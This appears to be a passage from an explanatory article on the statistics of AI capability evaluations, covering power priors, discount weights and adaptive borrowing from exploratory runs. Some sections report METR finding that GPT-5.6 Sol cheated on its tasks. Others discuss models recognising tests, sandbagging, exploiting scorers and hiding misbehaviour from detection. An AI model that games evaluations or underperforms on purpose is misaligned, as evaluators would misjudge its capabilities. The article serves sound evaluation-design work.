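|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is about 24 times as large and far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

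If the model had worked honestly, each of these attempts would have either succeeded or failed, so counting them all as failures and then all as successes gives a rough lower and upper limit for the honest result. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks.

The same choice would matter in the running example. Suppose the transcripts show that in two of the four exploratory successes, the model found the flag in a file that the evaluators had accidentally left exposed. The exploratory score is then 20% (2 in 10) if the evaluators count those two runs as failures, 25% (2 in 8) if they exclude them, or 40% (4 in 10) if they count them as successes. If the evaluators removed the file before the confirmatory round, the model could no longer succeed that way, and its score would fall even though its skill had not changed. In a hacking test, they would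 also have to decide whether exploiting an unintended flaw counts as evidence of the capability, preferably before they know how many successes depend on it.

The amount of cheating can also change between rounds. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. A confirmatory prompt with clearer rules may therefore lead to fewer successes by cheating, or to more honest attempts at tasks the model could have solved without cheating.

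A new scorer is the easiest change between rounds to correct, because evaluators can apply it to the saved transcripts of both rounds. Gringras first classified responses by searching for keywords, then had a language model judge the same responses. With the new scorer, an apparent 14-point fall for DeepSeek V3.2 became a rise of almost 4 points. Rescoring doesn't show which scorer is right, so someone still has to read a sample of the transcripts. By comparing responses with their scores, Gringras also found that a faulty text-matching rule had created a 48-point gap in another part of the study.

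### Reused tasks and recognised tests

If tasks or solutions leak into a model's training data between rounds, the later score on those tasks will rise. A model can also benefit from work that an earlier one left behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on another model's progress against the same target. Evaluators can prevent this by rebuilding each target from a clean copy before every run.

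New tasks avoid both problems, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of software tasks from 170 to 228 in January, its estimates for existing models changed. It attributed most of the change to the new tasks and random variation, and little of it to the new test software. Old items may also reappear even when the follow-up protocol calls for fresh ones, as happened in Gringras's research.

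Evaluators can tell a leak from a difference in difficulty by giving both sets of tasks to an older model whose training ended before the first set was published. If the older model does equally well on both sets and the model under test does much better on the first, a leak is the likely explanation. A more reliable precaution is to split the task pool at random before the exploratory round and reserve one part for the follow-up.

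A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. It could lower its score by holding back, or raise it by exploiting weaknesses in the scorer. Models may recognise a test more often in the confirmatory round, because standardised tasks can look more artificial than an expert's improvised requests. An example prompt in *AgentCyberRange* mentions a scorer and a budget of 500 rounds, which makes it fairly obvious that the task is a test.

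METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning and saw that a substantial amount of it was about the evaluation environment. Evaluators can look for such remarks in both rounds, but they should not rely on the absence of remarks as evidence that the model did not recognise a test. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less visibly, they may have learned to evade detection. Evaluators can also give the model two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. A difference in scores would be evidence that recognising a test affects the model's performance. If the scores do not differ, the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

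### Separating a change from luck

In the running example, Fisher's exact test on 4 successes in 10 and 6 in 40 gives a p-value of about 0.10. That figure overstates the evidence for a change, because the test assumes that the family was not chosen for its high first score. Evaluators therefore cannot learn much about exchangeability by comparing that family's two scores.

The evaluators could rerun the 19 families they did not select, with ten runs each under the confirmatory set-up. These families had 16 successes in 190 exploratory runs, so the evaluators could estimate the average change with a standard error of about 3 points. A general fall would suggest that the new set-up is harder. If the selected family fell while the others held steady, luck would be the more likely explanation, although the new set-up could still have affected the selected family differently. Leaving out the highest-scoring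 family makes the exploratory average for the other 19 slightly too low, but with so many families this matters little.

Evaluators can also run the old and new configurations side by side on the selected family. With 40 fresh runs each and a success rate of about 15%, the difference would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. Using the same tasks for both would usually reduce this error somewhat. Even so, the comparison would detect only large changes, so evaluators who find no difference should still check their records of what changed.

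If the records show a difference between the rounds that evaluators can undo, such as a new scorer or a larger token budget, they should do so before deciding how much to discount the exploratory round. If four of ten early runs succeeded, giving the ten runs the weight of five reduces their influence but leaves their success rate at 40%. If five of those runs were graded with the wrong scorer, rescoring them could change that rate.

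## Power priors with a fixed discount weight

After evaluators remove what differences they can between rounds, they still have to decide how much the exploratory runs should count. With a power prior, they express that choice as a discount weight. No published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to have used a power prior, so AI testers would have to borrow the method from medicine.

### The formula

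Chen and Ibrahim (2000), in *Power prior distributions for regression models*, introduced the power prior for researchers who begin a study with the raw data of a similar earlier one. They had in mind fields such as clinical trials and research on carcinogens, where large databases from earlier studies are common. The formula is

prior for the new study ∝ initial prior × (likelihood of the old data)^*a*0,

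where ∝ means "is proportional to". The initial prior represents what evaluators assume about the success rate before either round, the old data are the exploratory counts, and *a*0 is the discount weight.

Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so at *a*0 = 0 the weighted likelihood of the old data is 1 for every rate, and the old data have no effect. At *a*0 = 1 the formula is the ordinary Bayesian update, which pools the two rounds. A weight above 1 would count an old run for more than a new one, which rarely makes sense.

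An exponent between these extremes reduces how strongly the old data favour one rate over another. Four successes in ten runs favour a true rate of 40% over one of 10% by a factor of about 22. With *a*0 = 0.5 the factor is the square root of that, about 4.7, and with *a*0 = 0.25 it is about 2.2. The rate that fits the old data best is still 40% at every weight above 0.

The weight is fixed if evaluators choose it without using the follow-up's results. If they instead estimate it from how well the two rounds agree, they need an extra term in the formula. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) explain in *From priors to performance*, a tutorial on borrowing methods, that evaluators can leave this term out when the weight is fixed.

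A theoretical argument also supports discounting this way. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, cites a proof that the resulting posterior is the best compromise between ignoring the old data and counting them in full, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The proof takes *a*0 as given, so it does not help evaluators choose the weight.

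### The effective number of old runs

For successes and failures the calculation is short. If the initial prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the old data contain *s*0 successes and *f*0 failures, the power prior is

Beta(*a* + *a*0 × *s*0, *b* + *a*0 × *f*0).

In the running example, a weight of 0.5 turns 4 successes and 6 failures into 2 and 3, so a Beta(1, 1) initial prior becomes Beta(3, 4). The ten old runs now count as five, and in general *n*0 old runs count as about *a*0 × *n*0 runs, a number statisticians call the effective sample size.

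Some statisticians instead add both parameters of the Beta prior, a common practice described in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026). This gives a count of 7 here instead of 5, because it includes two from the initial prior. The extra two would hardly matter with thousands of patients, but with ten runs evaluators should say which count they are using.

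Counting each of the ten runs at half weight always gives the equivalent of 2 successes and 3 failures. If evaluators instead drew five of the runs at random and discarded the rest, they could get anywhere from 0 to 4 successes, so the answer would depend on the draw. Reznik shows that with large samples, discounting all the old data also predicts new results better than keeping a random subset of the same effective size.

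The follow-up's 6 successes and 34 failures then enter at full weight:

| Weight *a*0 | Old runs counted | Posterior | Mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(7, 35) | 16.7% | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | Beta(8, 36.5) | 18.0% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 5 | Beta(9, 38) | 19.1% | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | Beta(10, 39.5) | 20.2% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 10 | Beta(11, 41) | 21.2% | 0.56 |

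Whether evaluators think the model is probably above or below the threshold depends on the weight. The ten exploratory runs are a fifth of all the runs, but they can change the conclusion because the follow-up's result was close to the threshold.

At full weight the mean is 21.2%, although the two rounds together had exactly 20% successes. The mean is higher because the initial prior adds one success and one failure, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%.

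If the exploratory runs differ, evaluators can give each batch its own weight. Chen and colleagues give the formula for several old data sets, which raises each likelihood to its own exponent. Suppose six of the ten exploratory runs used the same tools as the follow-up and had 2 successes, while four used other tools and also had 2 successes. With weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the old data count as 2.2 successes in 6 runs, or 37% instead of the 40% that equal weights would give. Evaluators should divide the runs by their conditions, because dividing them by their results is another way of selecting a finding.

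### False alarms and misses

Suppose evaluators declare the capability over the threshold whenever the probability that the success rate exceeds 20% is more than one half. They know before the follow-up begins that the exploratory score was 4 in 10, so they can work out how many successes in 40 runs would lead to a declaration at each weight, and how often a model with a given true rate would reach that number.

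| Weight *a*0 | Successes needed | False alarms, true rate 10% | False alarms, true rate 15% | Misses, true rate 25% | Misses, true rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4% | 24% | 18% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 10% | 39% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 6 | 21% | 57% | 4% | 0.9% |

Compared with ignoring the exploratory round, counting it in full makes misses about a sixth as common when the true rate is 30%, but makes false alarms about five times as common when the true rate is 10%. If the true rate is 15%, the rate observed in the follow-up, full weight leads to a false alarm more than half the time.

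Borrowing from this exploratory round has the same effect on decisions as accepting weaker evidence from the follow-up. If evaluators ignored the exploratory round and required a probability of only 0.4, they would need 7 successes, the same number as with half weight. If they required 0.25, they would need 6, as with full weight.

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, show that this holds much more widely. In their example, 12 of 40 adults have responded to a cancer drug. Researchers then test the drug in 40 children and require a probability of at least 95% that the response rate exceeds 20%. Reaching that takes 13 responses without the adult data and 12 with the adult data at half weight, but the chance of a false positive at a true rate of 20% rises from 4.3% to 8.8%. The researchers can restore the old false-positive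 rate by raising the required probability to 97%, but then they need 13 responses again, so the adult data no longer make any difference.

For a test like this one, no rule has fewer misses at a given false-alarm rate than a cut-off on the number of successes. The old data are already fixed, so borrowing from them, even with more elaborate methods, can only move the cut-off or replace it with a worse rule.

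Kopp-Schneider and colleagues accept borrowing from old data in some cases. If the old data are reliable and consistent with the process that produces the new data, using them makes a wrong decision less likely. In their view, researchers should ask whether they can trust the old data, rather than whether borrowing would help for every possible true rate.

Whether borrowing from an exploratory score reduces wrong decisions depends partly on how common capable task families are. Suppose half of all families have a true rate of 10% and half have 30%. A score of 4 in 10 is then strong evidence for 30%. Among families with this score, the share of wrong decisions after the follow-up falls from 5.5% without borrowing to 2.8% at half weight and 1.9% at full weight. But if only one family in 20 has a true rate of 30%, the share rises from 4.8% without borrowing to 6.3% at half weight and 11% at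 full weight. These figures count a false alarm and a miss equally, though one may be worse than the other.

### Ways to justify a weight

The most direct way to justify the weight is to judge how similar the rounds were. *Systematically Defined Informative Priors in Bayesian Estimation*, a psychology paper, recommends giving earlier findings a heavy weight when their design is comparable to the new one and a light weight otherwise. Evaluators could compare the model version, tasks, elicitation and scoring, then judge how many exploratory runs should count as much as one run of the planned test. If they decide on two, the weight is 0.5.

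Because the weight is a judgement, two careful evaluators could choose 0.3 and 0.7 from the same records, and neither could show that the other was wrong. They should at least choose before seeing the follow-up's results. In a summary of its draft guidance, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration similarly tells drug companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial's protocol and to address its influence on the results.

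#### A planned effective sample size

Evaluators can instead decide how many runs the exploratory round should count as, and calculate the weight from that number. If they count it as five runs against the follow-up's 40, then *a*0 is 5 divided by the number of exploratory runs. The weight is 0.5 for ten exploratory runs and 0.05 for a hundred.

This makes the old data's influence easy to understand. According to the trade site Xtalks, the FDA's draft recommends that companies express a prior's influence in such terms, for example as an equivalent number of patients. This also prevents a large exploratory round from dominating the planned test. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, warn that with a fixed weight, the old data's influence grows in proportion to their sample size. A large old study can dominate the result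 even when the new data contradict it.

Evaluators still need a reason for choosing five, though, and they could derive the number from the error rates. In the example, five effective runs lower the requirement from 8 successes to 7, and the evaluators could ask whether they would accept that change based on the exploratory finding alone.

#### Variation between studies

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, connect the weight to how much true means vary between studies, which researchers can in principle measure. A hierarchical model gives each study its own true mean and treats these means as draws from a common distribution. If the means vary little, an old study is a good guide to a new one.

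Chen and Ibrahim take normally distributed data with known variances and assume nothing beforehand about the overall mean. Write *σ*² for the variance of a single observation in the old study, *n*0 for its number of observations and *τ*² for the variance of the true means between studies. The power prior and the hierarchical model then give exactly the same posterior if

*a*0 = 1 / (1 + 2*τ*²*n*0 / *σ*²).

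When the old study's average is used to estimate the new study's true mean, the weight *a*0 is the share of the error variance that comes from sampling. The old average differs from the old true mean by sampling error, with variance *σ*²/*n*0. The old and new true means also differ, with variance 2*τ*², because each varies separately around the overall mean. The total variance is *σ*²/*n*0 + 2*τ*². If the true means are identical, all the error is sampling error and *a*0 is 1.

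The formula is only approximate for success counts, especially with as few as ten runs, but it shows roughly how large the weights are. At a success rate of 20%, *σ*² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If true rates vary between rounds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ten exploratory runs get a weight of 0.76. The weight falls to 0.44 for a standard deviation of 10 points and to 0.17 for 20 points.

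With a standard deviation of 10 points, ten exploratory runs count as 4.4 runs and a hundred count as 7.4. The exploratory round can never count as more than *σ*²/(2*τ*²) = 8 runs, however many it had, because extra runs reduce only the sampling error.

Reznik finds a similar ceiling by asking which weight would best predict the new results if the size of the difference between the studies were known. For exploratory and confirmatory success rates of 30% and 20%, his formula gives a weight of 0.64 for ten old runs and a ceiling of about 18 effective runs. A weight that is somewhat too high or too low barely worsens the predictions, so a rough estimate of the difference is usually enough. However, he evaluates predictions, not decisions. When a result is close to a threshold, a small change in weight can reverse the decision even if it barely affects the predictions.

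Chen and Ibrahim illustrate their method with two trials of the HIV drug zidovudine, an earlier one with 823 patients and a later one with 183. Their estimate of the variation between the trials gives the earlier trial a weight of 0.415, so it counts as about 340 patients, nearly twice as many as the later one. Old data can therefore have more influence than new data even when their weight is below one half.

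They describe this value as a benchmark from which to try other weights. This is sensible because two studies contain little information about how much studies vary in general. AI evaluators may be able to estimate this variation better, since rerunning the 19 unselected families would also show them how far each family's rate moves between rounds. With ten runs per family in each round, though, a typical shift much smaller than 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

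### Why discounting does not undo selection

All these justifications assume that the old data are an unbiased measurement of something slightly different from what the follow-up test measures. The exploratory score in the example may instead be an inflated measurement of the same thing, and discounting gives that score less weight without lowering it.

When a family with a true rate of 20% reaches the cut-off, its exploratory score is on average 23 points too high. If evaluators pool both rounds at full weight, a fifth of the runs are exploratory, so the combined rate is on average 4.6 points too high. At half weight, the error falls to about 2.6 points. The error disappears only at a weight of 0, which also discards the genuine evidence from the exploratory round.

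No weight can turn the exploratory round into evidence for a lower rate. In the example, the probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.26 without the early runs, and every weight above 0 raises it. An analysis that conditions on how the evaluators selected the family can instead lower that probability, because 4 successes was the smallest number that could have led to a follow-up. Borrowing can only make a declaration easier in this design, because every family that gets a follow-up scored at least 40% in the first round, twice the threshold. If the selected family had scored 6 in 10, full weight would reduce the requirement to 4 successes in 40, a rate of 10%.

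Chen and Ibrahim's formula uses the number of old runs and the variation between studies, but not the number of task families searched, so it gives a result the same weight whether evaluators tested one family or picked the best of 200. It also assumes that the old study's true mean is as likely to be above the new one as below it, whereas selection favours high scores.

A larger exploratory round has a smaller winner's curse, which is a reason to trust each run more. But if the rounds differ, the hierarchical formula gives each run less weight as the number of runs grows. One discount weight cannot represent both effects. Evaluators worried about selection may still choose a low weight, but they should describe it as a rough precaution, since the formula does not justify it.

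Medicine has the same difficulty. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) cites Rebyota, a treatment made from gut bacteria that prevents a recurring bowel infection. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial formally included data from an earlier phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. Companies usually run a phase 3 trial because the phase 2 results looked promising, so the borrowed data have often been selected for promising results. A power prior would not remove the effect of that selection in either a drug trial or an AI evaluation.

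### The tipping weight

Since nobody can establish one correct weight, evaluators should report the result for a range of weights. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests repeating an analysis with several fixed weights to see how much the choice matters. Evaluators should also report the tipping weight, at which the conclusion changes.

In the example, the evaluators could declare the capability over the threshold only by arguing that an exploratory run deserves at least about 0.8 times the weight of a planned one. That would be hard to defend, given how they chose the family. Even without selection, the hierarchical formula gives a weight that high only if true rates vary between rounds by less than about 4.5 points.

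The evaluators could have worked out the tipping weight for every possible result before the follow-up began:

| Successes in 40 follow-up runs | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Not over the threshold at any weight |
| 6 | Over the threshold only if *a*0 is above about 0.8 |
| 7 | Over the threshold only if *a*0 is above about 0.3 |
| 8 or more | Over the threshold at every weight |

Suppose they had decided beforehand that any weight from 0 to 0.5 was reasonable. With 6 successes, they would reach the same decision at every weight in that range, but with 7 the decision would depend on the weight, and arguing further about similarity would probably not settle it. More follow-up runs would help more, because they reduce the exploratory round's influence at any weight. If the follow-up had 60 successes in 400 runs, adding the exploratory round at full weight would raise the success rate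 only from 15% to 15.6%.

Chen and Ibrahim's trials show the same kind of dependence in real data. With the earlier trial at full weight, the 95% interval for the drug's effect excluded zero. At their benchmark weight of 0.415, it narrowly included zero, and without the earlier trial it was very wide. A reader who saw only the full-weight analysis would have thought the evidence for the drug was stronger than it was.

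A decision can stay the same across all reasonable weights and still be quite uncertain. As the weight rises from 0 to 0.5, the probability that the model exceeds the threshold rises from 0.26 to 0.41, and evaluators would hide this if they reported only "not over the threshold". The tipping weight also depends on the probability they require to declare a crossing. Lowering that probability from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the tipping weight from 0.8 to about 0.46, which is inside the range they considered reasonable.

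The initial prior also matters, even when it looks neutral. Beta(1, 1) gives an 80% probability to rates above 20% before any testing. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), which Kopp-Schneider and colleagues use, the tipping weight rises to about 0.95. With Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, there is no tipping weight, because the probability of exceeding the threshold rises from 0.12 at *a*0 = 0 to just 0.35 at *a*0 = 1. Evaluators should vary the initial prior along with the discount weight, especially when both rounds are this small.

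## Letting the new data set the weight

Evaluators who cannot defend a fixed discount weight could let the follow-up set it. In adaptive borrowing (also called dynamic borrowing), exploratory runs count for more when the confirmatory result is close to theirs and for less when it is far away. This is attractive if the two rounds may differ in ways that nobody recorded, because a large gap between the scores automatically reduces the influence of the old runs. Selection also produces gaps between the rounds, so adaptive borrowing might seem to address that problem too.

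### The normalized power prior

The normalized power prior treats *a*0 as a second unknown alongside the success rate *p*. Evaluators give it a prior of its own, often the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The joint prior is

[initial prior × (likelihood of the old data)^*a*0 / *c*(*a*0)] × prior for *a*0,

where *c*(*a*0) is the normalizing constant, the total area under the initial prior times the weighted likelihood. Dividing by it turns the part in brackets into a proper probability distribution for *p* at every value of *a*0.

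The follow-up then updates both unknowns. A value of *a*0 becomes more probable if the follow-up result was likely under the prior it implies. In the running example, with a Beta(1, 1) initial prior, *a*0 = 0 gives every count from 0 to 40 successes the same probability, 2.4%. At *a*0 = 1, the exploratory runs give a Beta(5, 7) prior, under which the probability is 1.7% for 6 successes and 5.1% for 12. Six successes would therefore be mild evidence against full weight, and 12 would be evidence for it.

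Evaluators can ignore the constant *c*(*a*0) when the weight is fixed, but not when they estimate it. The likelihood of one particular sequence of 4 successes and 6 failures is tiny whatever *p* is, and raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. Without the constant, low weights would have an advantage for this reason alone. In the example, a weight of 0 would be 2,310 times as probable as a weight of 1 before any follow-up runs. The size of the advantage would also depend on how evaluators wrote the likelihood. If they used the likelihood of 4 successes in any order, which is 210 times as large, the ratio would be 11, although the data are the same. As Chen and colleagues explain, leaving out the constant makes the prior for *a*0 depend on the old data, so a prior meant to be neutral may favor some weights over others.

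### The robust mixture prior

A robust mixture prior combines two complete priors, one that accepts the old data in full and one that ignores them:

prior = *w* × Beta(5, 7) + (1 − *w*) × Beta(1, 1).

The starting weight *w* is the probability, before the follow-up, that the exploratory runs are a good guide to it. In *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2026) update *w* by multiplying its odds by a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the follow-up result under the first prior divided by its probability under the second.

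For 6 successes in 40, the Bayes factor is 1.7% / 2.4%, or about 0.69. A starting weight of 0.5 means even odds, so the odds become 0.69 to 1 and the weight falls to 0.41. For 12 successes, the Bayes factor is 2.1 and the weight rises to 0.68. The final estimate uses the new weight to average the pooled answer and the answer without borrowing.

The second prior, called "vague" or "weakly informative", affects the weight more than its name suggests. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues point out that it has to be a proper distribution. If it were spread evenly over an infinite range, it would give any result practically no probability, and the method would pool the studies however badly they disagreed. This can't happen with Beta(1, 1), because success rates lie between 0 and 1, but a milder version of the effect remains. If evaluators replace Beta(1, 1) with the more sceptical Beta(1, 9), which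 has a mean of 10%, the weight after 6 successes falls from 0.41 to 0.23.

### Test-then-pool

Test-then-pool is the oldest and simplest approach. Evaluators choose a significance level and test whether the success rates in the two rounds differ. They pool all the runs if the difference is not significant (a discount weight of 1) and discard the exploratory round if it is (a discount weight of 0).

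With 6 successes in the follow-up, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.097. Evaluators who test at the 5% level would pool the rounds, while those who test at the 10% level would discard the exploratory round. With 12 successes, the p-value is 0.71 and both groups would pool. Ten exploratory runs give the test little power, so at the 5% level evaluators would pool even if the follow-up had only 5 successes in 40, less than a third of the exploratory rate.

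### The running example at two results

The table compares the methods at the actual follow-up result, 6 in 40, and at a hypothetical 12 in 40. The normalized power prior starts from a uniform prior on *a*0, and the mixture prior starts from a weight of 0.5. The number of exploratory runs counted is ten times the average weight.

| Method | Old runs counted after 6 in 40 | Probability that the rate exceeds 20% | Old runs counted after 12 in 40 | Probability that the rate exceeds 20% |
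|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Normalized power prior | 4.6 | 0.40 | 5.5 | 0.97 |
| Robust mixture prior | 4.1 | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.97 |
| Test-then-pool, 5% level | 10 | 0.56 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Test-then-pool, 10% level | 0 | 0.26 | 10 | 0.98 |

The normalized power prior hardly adapts to the follow-up data. When the follow-up success rate doubles from 15% to 30%, it counts less than one extra exploratory run. The mixture prior adapts more, but it still counts four of the ten exploratory runs when the follow-up rate is far below the exploratory rate.

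Evaluators also still have to choose the starting weight, and that choice could decide the outcome. With 7 successes in 40, the mixture prior puts the model over the threshold if the starting weight is above about 0.35. With 6 successes, it would have to be above about 0.86. These cutoffs play the same role as the tipping weights for a fixed *a*0, and evaluators would have to defend their starting weight in much the same way.

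### What two studies reveal about the weight

Small samples only partly explain why the estimated weight moves so little. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Power priors for replication studies*, found the same problem in much larger samples. They analysed the "Labels" experiment, which tested whether people think a researcher who describes a group with a negative label disagrees with the group's opinions. The original study had 1,577 participants and found an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. Pawel and colleagues compared it separately with three replications by other laboratories, starting each time from a uniform prior on the weight.

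| Replication | Effect | Standard error | What the data implied about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09 | 0.05 | Slight peak near 0.2 |
| Second | 0.21 | 0.06 | Highest at 1, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 1 |
| Third | 0.44 | 0.04 | Sharp peak near 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.62 |

The second replication found exactly the original effect, yet almost any weight on the original study remained plausible. The third replication's result differed greatly from the original, which lowered the weight. But borrowing from the original study still widened the third replication's 95% interval for the effect, from 0.35 to 0.52 without borrowing to 0.31 to 0.50 with it.

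Pawel and colleagues also used Bayes factors to compare full pooling with two alternatives. The second replication gave a Bayes factor of 19 in favour of full pooling over ignoring the original study, but only 1.5 in favour of full pooling over a range of partial discounts. Even an infinitely large replication that found the same effect could not have raised that second factor above 1.9.

When the rounds agree perfectly, a higher weight predicts the result better only because its prior is more concentrated around the right value. For normally distributed data, a prior with four times as much information is only twice as tall at its peak. A weight of 1 therefore makes the result at most twice as likely as a weight of 0.25 does, however much new data arrives. If the weight starts with a uniform prior, perfect agreement can raise its average from 0.5 to at most 0.6.

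No such limit applies when the data sets disagree. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, prove for a broad class of regression models that the estimated weight converges to 0 in large samples if there is any discrepancy between the old and new data. If the true success rates in two rounds differed by a single percentage point, enough runs would lead evaluators to discard the first round. Losing it would hardly matter by then, since the follow-up would be precise enough on its own. In small samples, where borrowing from the first round could help most, the data contain little information about how much to borrow.

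Another drawback of a uniform prior on the weight is that it contains an assumption about how much true rates vary between rounds, and this assumption depends on the size of the exploratory round. By Chen and Ibrahim's formula linking weights to variation, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in the true rates if the exploratory round had ten runs and the success rate is near 20%. With a hundred runs, the same weight corresponds to about 3 points. But evaluators have no reason to think that a longer exploratory round makes the true rates more alike. *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Shen, Psioda and colleagues, 2024) shows how to avoid this problem by choosing a prior for the variation first and deriving the prior for the weight from it.

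Evaluators can also start from the largest difference between rounds that they would tolerate. The 2023 paper on optimal priors chooses the prior for the weight so that the method borrows heavily when the rounds agree and little when they differ by that maximum. The resulting priors often differ considerably from the uniform prior. In a hacking evaluation, testers might state before the follow-up that a difference of more than 10 points, for example, would make the exploratory runs irrelevant. They may find that easier to discuss than an exponent.

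### Proposals from 2026

In recent work, Wang, Wu and Chen of the FDA object that the starting weight in a mixture prior does not limit how much the method finally borrows. In the running example, the weight starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.68. To make adaptive borrowing easier to control, they divide the Bayes factor by the largest value it could have taken for any follow-up result. The adjusted factor is never above 1, so the final weight cannot exceed the starting weight.

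In the example, the Bayes factor reaches its maximum of about 2.5 when the follow-up has 16 successes in 40, matching the exploratory rate. With a starting weight of 0.5, Wang and colleagues' method gives a weight of 0.22 after 6 successes and 0.46 after 12. They also describe how to choose the starting weight and the number of new observations together, so that the study meets set targets for false positives and for detecting a real effect.

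Two analyses can also give the same answer while relying on the old data to very different degrees. Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026), in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, reviewed ways to measure borrowing after the fact and applied several methods to two sets of medical data. They found that methods with broadly similar estimates of the treatment effect differed in how much they borrowed and from which earlier studies, and they recommend reporting the amount borrowed next to the estimate. The same thing happens on a small scale in the running example, where the normalized power prior and the mixture prior both give a probability of 0.97 after 12 successes, but one counts 5.5 exploratory runs and the other 6.8.

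### Agreement with an inflated result

Adaptive methods offer some protection against selection. If a family's true rate is 10%, its most likely follow-up result is 4 successes in 40. The mixture prior then cuts the weight of the exploratory round from 0.5 to 0.24, even though the prior contains no information about how the evaluators chose the family. With only 2 successes, the weight would fall to 0.08.

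But the weight depends on the follow-up result, which is partly luck. Suppose the same family happens to succeed 7 times. The exploratory score of 40% then looks more plausible, so its weight doubles to 0.48. The mixture prior gives a probability of 0.54 that the rate exceeds 20%, compared with 0.41 without borrowing. That is enough for a false alarm if evaluators declare a crossing when the probability is above one half. The method therefore gives the inflated score more weight when the follow-up is misleadingly high, which is when evaluators most need an independent check.

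The mixture prior can also give the inflated score more weight when it does harm than when it helps. Suppose the true rate is 20%. If the follow-up happens to produce only 5 successes in 40, the inflated score would pull the estimate up towards the truth, but the mixture prior gives it a weight of only 0.33. If the follow-up produces 12 successes, the score pulls the estimate further from the truth, and its weight is 0.68. Averaged over all possible follow-up results at this true rate, borrowing from a score of 4 in 10 raises the estimate by 1.7 percentage points with the mixture prior and by 2.0 points with a fixed weight of 0.5, so adapting the weight removes only about a sixth of the upward pull.

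A high follow-up result confirms that the model has some ability, but it does not show that the exploratory score was accurate, so it does not make borrowing safe. For example, a family with a true rate of 30% might match that rate exactly in the follow-up, with 12 successes in 40. Families with this true rate that reach the cut-off have an average exploratory score of 46%, 16 points too high. Ten exploratory runs are too few for a comparison with the follow-up to reveal an error of that size, so every method in the table would still count more than half of them.

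These methods check whether one underlying rate could have produced both results. Like a fixed weight, they don't account for how many families the evaluators searched. Data carving corrects for selection by conditioning on how the evaluators chose the family.

### Power and strict control of false positives

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues found that borrowing cannot reduce misses without allowing more false alarms, and this limit also applies to adaptive methods. Once the exploratory round is over, an adaptive weight depends only on the follow-up result, so evaluators could write down in advance the decision for every possible number of successes.

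In the example, every method reduces to a minimum number of successes:

| Method | Successes needed in 40 | False alarms at a true rate of 15% | Misses at a true rate of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 8 | 24% | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues' capped weight | 8 | 24% | 18% |
| Robust mixture or normalized power prior | 7 | 39% | 10% |
| Test-then-pool, 10% level | 7 | 39% | 10% |
| Test-then-pool, 5% level | 6 | 57% | 4% |

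The mixture prior and the normalized power prior have the same error rates here as a fixed weight of 0.5. The cap that Wang and colleagues propose keeps the requirement at 8, so here the exploratory round does not affect the decision.

### The FDA's draft guidance

Drug regulators also have to weigh the benefits of borrowing against extra false positives. The FDA describes when it might relax its usual limit on false positives in its draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which it published for comment on 12 January 2026. The guidance appears not to have been finalised, since Wang, Wu and Chen still cited it as a draft in September 2026. Its recommendations are not binding on companies or the agency.

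Trials with a conventional analysis almost always keep the chance of a false positive at or below 2.5%. In the draft, the FDA says that this default may be inappropriate when a company borrows earlier data, and it describes two other ways to set the threshold for success. If the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, the company and the agency can interpret the final probability directly. A 98% probability that a drug works then means a 2% probability that it does not, and they can decide whether that risk is acceptable. The other way is to weigh benefits against risks, including the harm from approving a useless drug or rejecting a good one.

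A trial can be exempt from the usual false-positive limit only if the company and the FDA agree to it. The company then has to report other measures, such as the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. That probability depends on the assumed share of drugs that are effective, so the FDA wants it calculated under several assumptions, including pessimistic ones. In the running example, the benefit of a fixed weight also depended on how common capable task families are.

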